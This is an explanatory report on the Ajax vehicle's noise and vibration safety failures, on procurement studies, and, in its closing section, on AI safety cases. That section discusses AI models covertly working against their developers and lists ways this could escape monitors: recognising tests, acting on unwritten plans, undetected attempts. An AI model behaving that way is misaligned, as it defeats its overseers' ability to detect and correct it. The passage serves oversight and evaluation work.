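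### A workplace law used as a specification

Unlike the Chinook Mk3 contract, the Ajax contract did cover the hazard that caused problems, which was noise and vibration. It required the vehicles to comply with British law, including two sets of workplace regulations from 2005 on noise and vibration. These regulations limit how much noise and vibration a person is exposed to during a working day, not the amount a machine produces. Whether an Ajax complies therefore depends on how long the crew rides in it, how fast it travels, over what ground, and what hearing protection the crew wears. This means a noisy vehicle can be made to comply formally by shortening the ride.

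The legal limit for noise is an average of 87 decibels at the ear over an eight-hour day, after allowing for hearing protection. The loudest noise in Ajax was consistently around 117 decibels. Each increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, so noise at 117 decibels carries a thousand times as much as noise at 87. An unprotected person would reach the daily limit in about 29 seconds.

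| Reduction by the headset | Level at the ear | Time to reach the daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 decibels | 29 seconds |
| 20 decibels | 97 decibels | 48 minutes |
| 25 decibels | 92 decibels | about 2½ hours |
| 30 decibels | 87 decibels | 8 hours |

These times overstate the danger of an ordinary drive because they are based on constant noise at the highest level. Even so, an error of five decibels in the headset's assumed noise reduction changes the safe time by a factor of three. General Dynamics assumed in its safety evidence that the Army's standard headset would block enough noise. That headset did not officially count as protective equipment, and two parts of the ministry were confused about which of them should check that it worked in the vehicle.

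To stay within the limits, crews used a General Dynamics calculator that converted conditions such as speed and terrain into a maximum safe time on board. The firm had based it on a fairly small set of mostly its own data and left out some sources of noise and vibration. In January 2020, scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research agency, warned that the calculator might give figures that were too low. In September they reported an error in it, which meant that crews had been exposed to far more noise than anyone had thought.

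In its first safety notice on the problem, in December 2018, the ministry told crews to use the calculator for the time being and called for a design change to reduce vibration in the longer term. The reviewers saw no evidence that anyone made such a change while soldiers were at risk.

### What the trials crews reported

The Armoured Trials and Development Unit tested Ajax for the Army. Its crews first spent long periods in the vehicles in late 2019, during rehearsals for a formal trial. Vibration exceeded the legal limit on the first three days. The unit asked for measuring instruments on every vehicle and a quick engineering solution. General Dynamics agreed that measurements were needed, but the reviewers found no sign that it had installed the instruments.

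In December 2019 the unit wrote that the Army would "knowingly expose soldiers to what we believe to be excessive vibration". In February 2020 its commanding officer advised against starting the trial and called it "unethical" to rely on the contractor's unverified data and calculator. The trial still began in March, after the unit had accepted a compromise that let crew members stop if they felt symptoms of vibration. This was a poor safeguard against noise, because people often do not notice hearing damage while it is happening.

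In July five soldiers went to the medical centre with possible vibration symptoms, and in August three went with possible hearing loss. That month the Army and the ministry's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment and Support, signed the safety case that let the Household Cavalry begin training.

The procurement organisation also asked the Royal Navy's Institute of Naval Medicine to take measurements on the vehicles. In September the institute suggested cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, but the limit stayed at 30. Its full report in December warned that in the worst case a crew might exceed the vibration limit in about an hour. Because vibration exposure grows with the square root of time, reaching the limit that quickly implies vibration about 2.8 times as strong as the law allows over eight hours.

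How serious the problem looked depended on which records an official read.

| Record | Period | Noise and vibration entries |
|---|---|---|
| Trials unit's own spreadsheet | June 2020 to June 2021 | 75 events with symptoms or possible injury |
| General Dynamics' reporting system | December 2018 to May 2021 | 23 reports |
| Army's central incident office | Up to November 2020 | 12 incidents |
| Minutes of the joint safety panel | December 2019 to March 2020 | No injuries |

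The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. But the safety panel's minutes did record twisted ankles and trapped fingers, which suggests that its members thought of an injury as something sudden and visible.

General Dynamics' own crews insisted that they had not had these problems. Officials treated the two accounts as contradictory and asked for more data. But the contractor's crews' accounts were weaker evidence than the soldiers'. A manufacturer's test driver has some reason not to complain, and may drive for shorter periods or with different equipment. Soldiers' reports can mislead too, especially once crews have learned from publicity to look for symptoms. But in early 2020 there had been little publicity, and the reviewers found that the Army tacitly expected soldiers to put up with discomfort, so the true number of cases was probably higher than the number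 reported.

### Where the first warnings stopped

The trials unit sent its warnings up the normal chain of command. Its commanding officer did not formally raise the February objection through the ministry's separate chain of "duty holders", who are personally accountable for risks to life. The next duty holder up and the programme's senior responsible owner, the official accountable for delivering it, both told the reviewers that they had first heard of the problem in September 2020.

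The scientists sent their warnings separately, to the procurement organisation. The reviewers found that it did not accurately pass on this expert advice to the Army. The Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's safety regulator, issued a third warning in May 2020, in a document called "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX". It withdrew the document three days later because of doubts about the evidence and a lack of consultation.

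The procurement minister's office heard about excessive noise on 9 November 2020, the day the ministry banned crews from driving the vehicles. Officials described the problem as a late discovery, although the trials unit had given written warnings eleven months earlier.

A warning can easily get lost in a long reporting chain. In a hypothetical chain of four people who each pass a warning on at full strength 80% of the time, it would reach the top undiluted only 41% of the time. With a second, separate chain that had the same weaknesses, the chance of at least one undiluted warning reaching the top would rise to 65%. Duty holders can provide that second chance only if people report their concerns to them.

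The Army had its own team of specialists who measured noise, but officials sent their questions back to the project team and the research agency instead. The Army had closed its working group on noise and vibration in 2018. As with the Chinook, the ministry had experts, but they had too little influence on the decision. Aircraft had the Military Aviation Authority, created after the Nimrod review, but no independent body certified new land vehicles.

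By December 2021 the ministry had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from Ajax. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health, 17 were still seeing specialists, and 40 had declined an assessment or not yet attended one. Eleven had been advised to limit their long-term exposure to noise, including four who had developed hearing problems while working on Ajax. Four others had left the forces, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The ministry said Ajax might have contributed but that it could not yet establish a causal link.

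An internal ministry team wrote the 2021 review in about three weeks, while the ministry was in dispute with General Dynamics over the same faults. The review's statement that the vehicle did not meet the contract is therefore one side's position. Its criticisms of the ministry are more convincing, because the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

The ministry also restricted how the vehicles could be used. In September 2021 there were 27 limitations, 22 of them for safety, according to the National Audit Office. Such limits protect crews, but a trial conducted within them cannot show whether the vehicle is safe without them.

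The ministry then asked a senior lawyer, Clive Sheldon, to examine how it shared and escalated problems. According to Civil Service World, Sheldon (2023), *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, found errors of judgement and poor relations between defence bodies but no misconduct, and said optimism bias had "infected some of the thinking" of senior officials. Sheldon was not asked to decide whether the ministry or its contractors were to blame. The minister who presented the report told the Commons that Ajax had "turned the corner", according to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*.

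### "Demonstrably safe"

Initial operating capability is the formal declaration that a first unit can use a new system on operations, which for Ajax meant that the Army could deploy a squadron. The Army signed off the declaration on 15 September 2025 and the minister did so on 5 November, according to a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026).

The minister, Luke Pollard, knew the vehicle's history, and the day before the announcement he sought reassurance about its safety from five people: the programme's senior responsible owner, the national armaments director (who oversees defence procurement), and three senior generals, including the head of the Army. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, writes that they falsely told him the safety problems were in the past. Pollard said he had been told Ajax was "demonstrably safe", according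 to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*.

Pollard was sensible to ask five people, but if they all relied on the same briefing, their answers added as little as the extra signatures on the Nimrod safety case. He would have learned more by speaking to a trials crew himself or by asking for the evidence behind the word "demonstrably", such as recent measurements or the crews' latest complaints.

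Exercise Titan Storm began on Salisbury Plain just over a week after the announcement. The Army stopped it after eight days, on 22 November, after soldiers from the Household Cavalry and the Royal Lancers had been vomiting and shaking. In his first statement to Parliament, Pollard said around 30 soldiers had symptoms (Pollard, 2025, *Wednesday 26th November 2025*), and later counts give 33 or 35. He paused training on Ajax and in December halted trials as well.

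A review of the advice to ministers, which reported in January 2026, found that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level" and that briefings did not cover the full range of risks (Markson, 2026, *'Angry is an understatement'*). Pollard withdrew the declaration of operating capability, and the ministry removed the senior responsible owner from the job. Forces News reported that Pollard had earlier declined to tell the chair of the Commons Defence Committee whether officials had misled him.

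### What made the soldiers ill

The Army's safety investigators finished in April 2026. According to Pollard (2026), *Tuesday 28th April 2026*, they found that noise and vibration were below the legal limits and that the symptoms had a combination of causes rather than a single one. Some were mechanical, such as incorrect track tension and loose or missing bolts on the engine deck. Others were the cold, poor air quality inside the vehicles, and differences in the crews' training and experience. *Ajax the show must go on*, in the Army's magazine Soldier, reported that most of the symptoms were temporary and that everyone had returned to normal duties.

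Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly told MPs that the crews had not operated or maintained the vehicles properly, and that Ajax posed no safety concerns when used as designed (Forces News' *Army blames Ajax safety incident on armoured vehicle not being operated properly*). A panel of 51 outside experts agreed in July that the vehicle was safe "when operated and maintained within the correct parameters", according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026). The panel also made 41 recommendations, on subjects including maintenance, training, motion sickness, vibration and noise.

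Like any safety case, this claim holds only under stated conditions, so its value depends on whether soldiers can keep to them. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that crews should do maintenance checks every time they stop. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called this "an insult to intelligence", according to Dartford's *MPs question if Army's £6.3 billion Ajax…*. The committee pointed out that the ministry had not explained how crews could do the checks during long periods of combat. A design that is safe only if crews never make a lapse is not safe enough for tired soldiers. If a crew stops 12 times a day and completes each check properly 95% of the time, it will get through the whole day without a lapse only 54% of the time.

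General Dynamics has cited 42,000 kilometres of trials with measuring instruments on board. If nobody fell ill over that distance and each vehicle covered 60 kilometres a day, the trials provided 700 vehicle-days without illness. By the rule of three, illness would then affect fewer than one vehicle-day in 233. The 23 vehicles in Titan Storm could have accumulated at most 184 vehicle-days, so at that rate the Army should have expected illness in at most one vehicle. More than 30 people fell ill, so the exercise probably differed from the trials in ways that mattered, such as the state of the tracks, the weather or the experience of the crews. More driving under trial conditions would not have revealed those differences.

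### How a vehicle can meet a limit and still harm its crew

Daily vibration limits apply to averages, so a crew can stay within them despite short periods of severe shaking. The British limit for whole-body vibration is 1.15 metres per second squared, averaged over eight hours. Suppose a crew spends ten minutes at 5 metres per second squared, more than four times that figure, and the rest of the eight hours at 0.5. The legal method squares each level before averaging, which gives the ten severe minutes extra weight, but the daily result is still about 0.87, which is below the limit.

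The limit may also be based on the wrong kind of movement. Motion sickness comes mainly from swaying slower than about one cycle every two seconds. The legal measure gives little weight to such slow movement because it is designed to prevent back injuries and similar harm from years of faster vibration. Soldiers could therefore vomit in a vehicle that is well within the vibration limit. The expert panel's attention to motion sickness fits this explanation but does not prove that this happened on Salisbury Plain.

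The regulations also treat each hazard separately. Noise, vibration, cold and bad air can each be tolerable alone and still make people ill together, which is close to what the Army's investigators concluded. Measurements also reflect only the vehicle's condition at the time. A vehicle may pass when its tracks are correctly tensioned and every bolt is in place, but might fail after a week in the mud.

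The soldiers' symptoms were therefore evidence in their own right. A reading below the limit ruled out one explanation for the illness but could not show that the vehicle was harmless. The ministry made a different mistake in 2020, when officials preferred the contractor's calculator even though the soldiers' complaints agreed with much of the technical evidence.

### What Simcock found

Pollard asked Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's projects authority, to assess the four earlier reviews and the events that led the ministry to declare Ajax ready. The ministry published his report, *The Second Armoured Cavalry Programme Lessons Learnt Review*, on 30 November 2026. Felstead quotes its finding that Ajax's quality at the time of the declaration was "well short of what would have been required for deployment on actual operations". Simcock described "a plethora of design and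 build-quality issues" that made the vehicles unreliable and hard to operate, maintain and train on.

Simcock called the programme's safety culture "outdated and immature" and wrote that leaders often disregarded concerns that staff raised. Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* reports that some soldiers who had tested Ajax felt the Army had used them as "human 'crash test dummies'". Simcock also wrote of "toxic positivity", a tendency to ignore, suppress or reject negative evidence, according to *Altay Tankı gümbür gümbür gelirken ünlü tank projesinde kriz patladı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit.

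But he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers (Fox and Lion, *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review*, 2026). This is plausible because a warning can be lost as it is passed up, without anyone lying. A crew might report that the vehicle makes people sick, a manager might write that some users have reported discomfort, and a director might write that the team is managing the remaining issues. Each is a defensible summary of the one before, but the minister reads only the director's version.

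Simcock's findings conflict less with the Army's than the headlines suggest, because the Army investigated what had made the soldiers ill and Simcock examined whether the vehicle had been ready. A vehicle can meet the legal limits for vibration and still break down too often to take to war. The two accounts also overlap, since a loose bolt may result from poor maintenance or poor manufacturing. Officials who stressed maintenance put the responsibility on the soldiers, but Simcock's evidence on build quality shifts much of it back to the factory and the people who accepted the vehicles.

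Senior officials and officers may also have disagreed openly. Newsbomb's Greek report on the review, *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax*, says that the commander of land forces had told the ministry that Ajax was not ready, and that the declaration went ahead without his approval. If that is right, Pollard's question the day before was too narrow, because he asked about safety, and an officer could honestly have thought the vehicle safe but not ready.

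Simcock found it dispiriting that he saw many of the failings Sheldon had seen, although the programme's leadership had changed completely in between. He concluded that the causes were cultural and systemic rather than the poor decisions of a few individuals. If he is right, removing the senior responsible owner in January was unlikely to solve much.

### Declaring readiness before the exercise

By 2025 the Ajax programme was eight years behind its planned in-service date of 2017. The fleet it was meant to replace had passed its planned retirement date of 2023, and a minister had told Parliament to expect more than 180 deployable Ajax vehicles by the end of the year, so everyone involved had reason to want the vehicle declared operational. The Conservative defence spokesman Ben Obese-Jecty blamed the failures on pressure to make that declaration before the vehicle was ready, according to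 Antena 3's *Raport îngrijorător despre blindatul Ajax al armatei britanice*, a Romanian summary of the BBC's coverage. Obese-Jecty is a political opponent, but Pollard has since said that what happens next will depend on evidence and not "artificial timelines".

The pressure was more harmful because the declaration came before Titan Storm, the most realistic test described in any of these reviews. The exercise put ordinary crews in the vehicles for days at a time, in November weather, with the maintenance they could manage in the field. Had the Army run it in October, some soldiers would probably still have fallen ill, but the minister would have had their reports before he decided. Waiting would have delayed the programme, already eight years behind, by a few more weeks.

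### The £2.2 billion and the "better customer"

On the day the ministry published Simcock's report, it added £2.2 billion to the budget, bringing the total to about £8.5 billion. Pollard said that most of the new money would pay for long-term maintenance and support, which the ministry had always planned to buy, although headlines described it as the cost of fixing Ajax. The rest will go on improvements such as an automatic track tensioner, more comfortable crew positions and better protection, if they pass their trials. The tensioner addresses one of the causes the Army's investigators identified by automating a task that soldiers had to remember to do.

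The support contract is meant to reward reliability and quality instead of paying mainly for a stock of spare parts. That gives General Dynamics a reason to build vehicles that break down less often, as long as the ministry measures breakdowns itself and crews feel free to report them.

General Dynamics must also report to Pollard's office every 30 days on a programme to improve quality. Regular reports inform the minister without passing through several layers of officials. But the contractor is still describing its own work, and Boeing sent the American government reassuring reports on its spy satellites while the satellite programme was failing. The reports will be more useful if the ministry's own inspectors check a sample of vehicles against them.

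The ministry says it must become a "better customer" that sets clearer requirements, asks more questions and manages programmes more tightly at every stage, according to Yeni Akit. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, the commander of land forces, conceded that "we did not listen well enough". Similar promises followed the Chinook and Sheldon reports, so the ministry's handling of the next awkward complaint from a crew will be better evidence of whether it has changed than this statement.

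Production and testing still overlap. General Dynamics kept building vehicles while training was suspended, and the ministry had resumed accepting them by July 2026. *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that it had accepted 227 of the 589 by September. If the new track tensioner and the other changes pass their trials, the Army will have to refit those vehicles or run a fleet built to different standards.

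## What large samples of contracts show about expert buyers and competition

Ajax and the other programmes described so far are well known because they went wrong. Auditors and judges seldom spend months on a contract that went well. Their reports can show how a small government staff or a low bid contributed to one failure, but not how often buyers in the same position succeed.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programmes, 700 have too few government engineers, 300 have enough, and 10% of each group fail. An investigator who studies only the 100 failures will find too few engineers in 70 of them and may well blame the shortage. The investigator would also have to count the 900 successes to see that the shortage made no difference. The wartime records of damaged bombers had the opposite gap, since they covered only the aircraft that came back.

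Some of the cases allow a partial comparison. Boeing's radar satellites worked although its optical ones failed, and SpaceX built a reliable capsule under the same NASA programme as Starliner. But each pair differs in several ways, so researchers have looked for patterns in the records of thousands of contracts, most of them American.

### Whether competent buyers get better results

Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied 122,533 US federal contracts for construction and services from 2010 to 2015. Half were worth less than $87,000. On average, a contract took 486 days instead of the planned 244 and cost $892,000 instead of $532,000.

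The study measured competence with a government survey that asks federal employees to rate the overall quality of their unit's work, from "very poor" to "very good". It averaged the answers within each of 96 bureaus, which are divisions of larger agencies. Most respondents do not buy anything, so the score reflects how well the whole office works. The score is also a self-assessment, and NASA had one of the two highest in the years when it misjudged Boeing over Starliner.

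Comparing agencies directly can hide the benefits of competence because, according to Decarolis and colleagues, the most competent agencies make more difficult purchases. Similarly, the best hospital in a city may have the most deaths because it takes the sickest patients. On an index where 1 means no overrun, NASA scored 0.75 for cost and 0.68 for time, while the Department of Veterans Affairs scored 0.86 and 0.71 despite having one of the lowest competence ratings.

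To separate cause from correlation, the study used deaths among a bureau's staff, which can make the bureau less competent without making its contracts harder. It used two measures: whether a white-collar employee under 50 who earned at least $50,000 had died, and whether any of the bureau's white-collar employees had died in the state where the contractor did the work.

A death in the same state was associated with a competence rating 0.14 standard deviations lower and cost performance 0.06 standard deviations lower. If the death harmed the contract only by making the bureau less competent, a one standard deviation increase in competence improves cost performance by about 0.4 standard deviations (0.06 divided by 0.14). Using both measures together, Decarolis and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 for cost and 0.36 for time.

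A rise of one standard deviation in a bureau's competence, roughly the step from an average bureau to one better than five in six others, reduced days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and renegotiations by 1.3 per contract, or about half. If every bureau matched the one at the 90th percentile, the average contract would finish 39.5 days sooner and overrun by $120,000 less.

These large effects depend on the deaths working like a fair experiment. A comparison that did not use the deaths, but adjusted for the agency and the size of the contract, gave an effect on cost of only 0.05. As the researchers argue, hard contracts may hide most of the benefit of competence in that comparison, but the estimates based on deaths may also reflect something other than competence. A death leaves a vacancy, which can delay a contract in any office. Large bureaus are also more likely to lose someone in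 a given year. About 91% of the contracts came from bureaus that had lost at least one of the younger, better-paid employees, so the method may partly be comparing large bureaus with small ones. The researchers adjusted for how much each bureau bought, but this only partly corrects for differences in size.

When the researchers compared each bureau with itself over time, the effect was not statistically significant. They attribute this to how little the ratings changed in six years. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

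Staff deaths did more harm while a bureau was preparing a contract than after it had signed. This fits the Chinook Mk3, whose buyers lost their chance to get the safety evidence before they signed. Ratings of how well colleagues cooperated accounted for 83% of the variation in competence ratings, more than skills or incentives did. Some of that must come from people who like their office and give it high marks for everything. But the Chinook and Ajax cases suggest that cooperation matters, since the Ministry of Defence made poor use of its own specialists.

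Two weaker, correlational studies support the same conclusion. *Competing for What* (Lamothe and Lamothe 2010) found that social service contractors in Florida kept to their contracts better in districts with more capacity to manage contracts. In a survey for *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024), experts broadly agreed that American state highway departments had become more understaffed and that relying on consultants raised costs.

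### When closer checking slows the work

More oversight can make delays and cost overruns worse. Calvo, Cui and Serpa studied a federal rule under which officials actively oversee a contractor if the project's budget is above a cutoff, and otherwise waive most checks. Projects just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a jump in delays or overruns there is probably due to the oversight. They found that oversight increased delays by 6.1% to 13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4% to 1.6%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019). It did the most harm when the contractor was new to public work. With experienced contractors, it did little harm and sometimes helped.

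This result seems to conflict with the satellite and Starliner inquiries, which blamed too little oversight. It fits better with the work on competence, because more supervision does not necessarily mean more competent supervisors. Delay is also a poor measure of whether oversight was worthwhile. If an inspector finds a bad weld and has it redone, the project takes longer and costs more than if the contractor had painted over it.

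### What happens when more firms bid

American defence offices must generally advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to cost more than $25,000. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, used this rule to study about 86,000 contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. A $26,000 contract should differ little from a $24,000 one, except that officials are more likely to advertise it. The share they advertised rose from about 30% just below the threshold to 50% just above. Some officials kept their estimates under $25,000 to avoid the rule, but correcting for this barely changed the results.

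Advertising a contract brought in about 2.3 more bids, against an average of 3.5, and lowered the price by 6%. But crossing the threshold also raised the share of contracts with a cost overrun by about 1.4 percentage points. Since the rule changed whether officials advertised for only about one contract in five, the effect of advertising itself is about five times as large, or roughly 7 percentage points. Delays became more common by a similar amount.

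Advertising a contract could make overruns more likely because the same firms do worse work or because different firms win. Among firms that had won several contracts, Carril and colleagues found that advertising raised the chance of an overrun by 7.6 percentage points. When they compared each firm only with itself, the increase shrank to 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that advertising mostly attracts a different kind of winner, which is the problem of hidden quality that Akerlof described. But the margin of error on the 2.2-point estimate is nearly six points either way, so the same firms may also have done somewhat worse work.

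Lower bids tended to go with larger overruns, consistent with the winner's curse, but the correlation was weak (about −0.15).

The results also depended on what the military was buying. The researchers treated a type of purchase as complex if small contracts for it usually ran over budget. Advertising lowered prices by 4% for the simplest quarter of purchases and 9.6% for the most complex, but it clearly increased overruns and delays only for the most complex quarter. A mathematical model of how firms decide to bid suggested that advertising lowers the final cost of simple purchases and raises that of complex ones. Varying the rule with the complexity of the purchase would save about 1.5%, or $104 million a year.

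This agrees with the satellite case, where competition for a very complex system produced a low price and a bad result. But the "complex" purchases here include housekeeping and running buildings, and officials nearly always had to take the lowest acceptable bid. Satellite buyers can weigh a proposal's technical quality if they have staff who can judge it. An earlier Italian study by Coviello and Mariniello, which Carril and colleagues discuss, found that publicity lowered prices without causing delays. The Italian auctions excluded the lowest bids, which may have kept out some firms that would have performed poorly.

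### Negotiating instead of holding an auction

Private owners spend their own money and can choose how to hire a builder. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (2009), Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 and concluded that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few firms can bid.

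The reasoning is that a firm that points out a mistake in the plans during an auction helps its rivals, so it does better to keep quiet, bid low and charge for the correction after it has won, when changing builders would be expensive. An owner who negotiates with one trusted builder can hear about the mistake while it is still cheap to fix.

The study mainly shows what owners chose, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of how the buildings turned out. A public buyer that negotiates also gives up the chance to compare bids, so it depends more on its own staff to judge whether the price and technical claims are reasonable.

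### Which contracts the government ends early

Brunjes (2016), in *Designing For Success*, measured failure differently, by whether the US government ended a contract before the work was complete. Officials can end a contract "for convenience" when they no longer want the work, or "for default" or "for cause" when the contractor has failed to perform.

| Type of early ending | Contract awarded by competition | Five or more bids | Contractor had worked for the agency before |
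|---|---|---|---|
| For convenience | 25% more likely | 30% more likely | 22% less likely |
| For default | twice as likely | 82% more likely | 14% less likely |
| For cause | three times as likely | three times as likely | half as likely |

The larger multiples apply to rare events. Brunjes's expected figures for one group of contracts imply that officials ended only about 2% of all the contracts for default and less than 1% for cause. *Competition and Federal Contractor Performance* (Brunjes 2020), a later article, covered nearly 25,000 contracts and again found more performance problems after competition, and fewer where the agency and the contractor had worked together before.

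These figures may partly reflect how easily a buyer can find a replacement, since a buyer with no other bidders may have to keep a poor contractor. Brunjes doubted this, because ending a contract is always costly and terminations were no more common in construction or computing, where many firms compete. But Hunter, Sanders and Huitink, in a report on defence contracts for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found fewer terminations in industries with fewer large firms, as one would expect if buyers keep bad contractors for lack of a better one. For much the same reason, the acting head of the National Reconnaissance Office asked Congress not to cancel Boeing's satellites.

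The advantage of experienced contractors is also hard to interpret, because agencies tend to rehire firms that did well. Experience can therefore suggest good performance on average and still be a bad reason to skip the checks on a particular contract, as NASA found with Boeing.

Contracts that reimbursed the contractor's costs were also much more likely to end early than other types. Brunjes points to their weak incentives, but agencies use these contracts for work that is too uncertain to price, and such work would fail more often under any terms. Boeing failed on the optical satellites with its costs covered and on Starliner at a fixed price, so the cases do not show that either form of payment works better.

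Contracts awarded under simplified rules, which give officials wide discretion, were less likely to end early. Decarolis and colleagues found that competence had a larger effect when officials had more discretion. Discretion seems to help competent buyers most, which supports the 1990s reformers' case for cutting rules but not for cutting the staff who have to use that discretion.

### Why these studies say little about safety

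Decarolis, Carril and Brunjes all used the same federal database, which records prices, dates and changes to contracts. It does not record whether the equipment was safe or whether the contractor's technical claims were true. The work on the Nimrod safety case would have appeared in such a database as a completed contract. If the customer had sent it back because 40% of the hazards were still open, the database would have shown a delay and probably an overrun.

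Some evidence suggests that the measures reflect quality as well as punctuality. In earlier research on large computing contracts, Carril found that overruns and delays went with worse ratings from officials, who had to base them on facts such as how much of the time a system was available. But a buyer notices within days when a computer system is down, while a safety flaw can go unnoticed for much longer, as it did on the Nimrod, which flew for more than 30 years before the fire.

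Adding accidents to the database would not be enough either. Suppose that one contract in 10,000 led to a serious accident, and that expert buyers had half as many accidents as other buyers. If each group had managed half of the 122,533 contracts that Decarolis and colleagues studied, the expert buyers would have had about four accidents and the others about eight. If expertise made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 39% of the time.

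## Frontier AI developers' safety cases and the people who check them

Governments have even fewer past contracts to learn from when they buy AI, and they record few of the lessons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by the US departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government. None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record lessons from these purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a system that looked for signs of suicide risk in veterans' survey answers because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Staff documented no lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

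Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write their own safety cases and risk reports on whether those models could cause a disaster. In 2025 and 2026, some of them began to let outsiders check these documents. The risk of disaster is a separate question from whether a chatbot gives good answers, which is mainly what an agency buying one wants to know.

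### Buying AI without enough experts

Officials at all four agencies and the Department of Commerce told GAO that they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. A Veterans Affairs team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to write good criteria for comparing bids. Homeland Security staff buying a system to detect unusual activity on computer networks said the shortage had delayed their work.

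Some of the contracts were as incomplete as the one for the Chinook Mk3. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which searches overhead images for possible targets, without clear written requirements because it wanted the system quickly. Officials then found they could not hold the suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries, and they wrote firmer requirements into later contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline for a disaster-planning system, so it could not make the supplier test the system after signing. GSA received a chatbot it had not asked for as an extra with some maintenance software.

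The current rules are in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It tells agencies to involve technical, legal and security staff in each purchase, and to write contract terms on data rights, testing and dependence on a single supplier. It also encourages them to test a product before committing to it and to keep testing it afterwards. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the supplier cannot see and that resembles the data the system will handle in use. That would prevent rehearsals like those that spoiled the radiation detector tests. But agencies still need people who can design such evaluations, and staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.

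Maven's managers checked suppliers' claims by giving several firms small contracts and testing their products before buying more. GSA does it by running the leading models through the same tests over time, so it can see whether a new version is worth its higher price.

### Government testing before release

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models for security weaknesses and develops methods that others can use. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it new models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Britain's AI Security Institute, also a government body, tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether users can get round their safeguards. It took part in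 evaluating Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to the Greek magazine LiFO.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up another voluntary scheme, in which developers give the US government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models qualify, based on how well they can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The order rules out licensing, so an agency that finds a serious problem under this scheme can only try to persuade the developer to delay the release.

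Even a voluntary scheme gives officials influence they could misuse. The order lets agencies help choose which outside partners get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use this power against companies it was in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

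### What a developer's safety case contains

Most safety cases for AI models argue that the model is incapable of some serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. Claims of inability are the easiest to test, but they become outdated as models improve. Claims about what a model would try to do could hold for longer, but they are much harder to support.

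Anthropic used all three kinds of argument in its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage. It considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act on harmful aims of its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic argued that its tests had found no consistent harmful aims, that the model was poor at carrying out complicated plans without revealing them, and that monitoring had some chance of catching an attempt.

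In November 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, divided a similar argument into four claims for Apollo to check. The claims concern what Apollo calls subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the claims and much of the evidence that Apollo will see. The last column below gives one way each claim could be wrong.

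| Claim | Main evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of what the training rewarded | A scoring flaw may have rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | OpenAI's results and Apollo's own tests | The model may recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in use inside OpenAI | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | The monitors may have missed attempts |
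| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The reasoning that models write out as they work | A model may act on a plan it never writes out |

The claims depend on one another, because a clean record inside the company is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt at subversion. Suppose they watch 10,000 tasks and flag nothing. If they catch every attempt, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the model attempts subversion in fewer than 0.03% of tasks. If they catch only one attempt in ten, the limit rises to 0.3%. The record sets no limit on attempts that use a method the monitors never catch.

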